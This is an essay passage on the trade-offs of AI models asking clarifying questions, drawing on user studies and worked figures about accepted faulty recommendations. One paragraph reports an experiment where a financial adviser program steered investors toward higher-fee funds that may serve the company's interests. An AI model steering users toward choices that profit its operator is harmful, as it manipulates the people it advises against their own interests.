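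The assistant should save the user's stated requirements before asking any questions, then check the finished recommendation against each of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra checks on the parts that the user's answers shaped, since users are least likely to catch faults there. If users accept 52% of faulty recommendations after questions and 39% without them, a check that removed a quarter of the faults would cancel out the increase in accepted faults. For faults in the parts the questions covered, where acceptance was 60%, the check would have to remove about a third.

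A general warning is a weak substitute for naming the specific problem. In another of Hildebrand and Bergner's experiments, an adviser recommended more actively managed funds, which charge higher fees. Investors who had used the chat put 44% of their portfolio in such funds without a warning and 40% with a notice that the program might serve the company's interests, but the difference was not significant. Those who had used the ordinary form put in about 33% with or without the notice. A general warning may leave users with only a vague suspicion, whereas telling them that the bracket arrives a week too late would let them know what is wrong.

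There is still a good case for asking. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two assistants, one of which actively asked for missing details. They rated that one more helpful and better tailored to their situation. These results are again ratings, but the paper also cites a study of how missing details affect accuracy. Language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when given the full description, but did less than half as well when members of the public described the same scenarios to them.

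Questions also led people to accept more correct recommendations. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were faulty and users behaved as they did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, those who answered no questions would accept 549 correct recommendations and 39 faulty ones. Those who answered two questions would accept 684 correct ones and 52 faulty ones. The faulty share of accepted recommendations would rise only from 6.6% to 7.1%.

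Asking would thus spare users 135 unnecessary rounds of changes but lead to 13 more broken requirements. That is worthwhile unless a broken requirement is more than about ten times as bad as a round of changes. For a traveller who could miss her mother's dinner, it might well be. The assistant should still ask her about the suitcase, but before booking it should tell her that the total is now €15 over her limit and let her decide whether to pay more or pack less.
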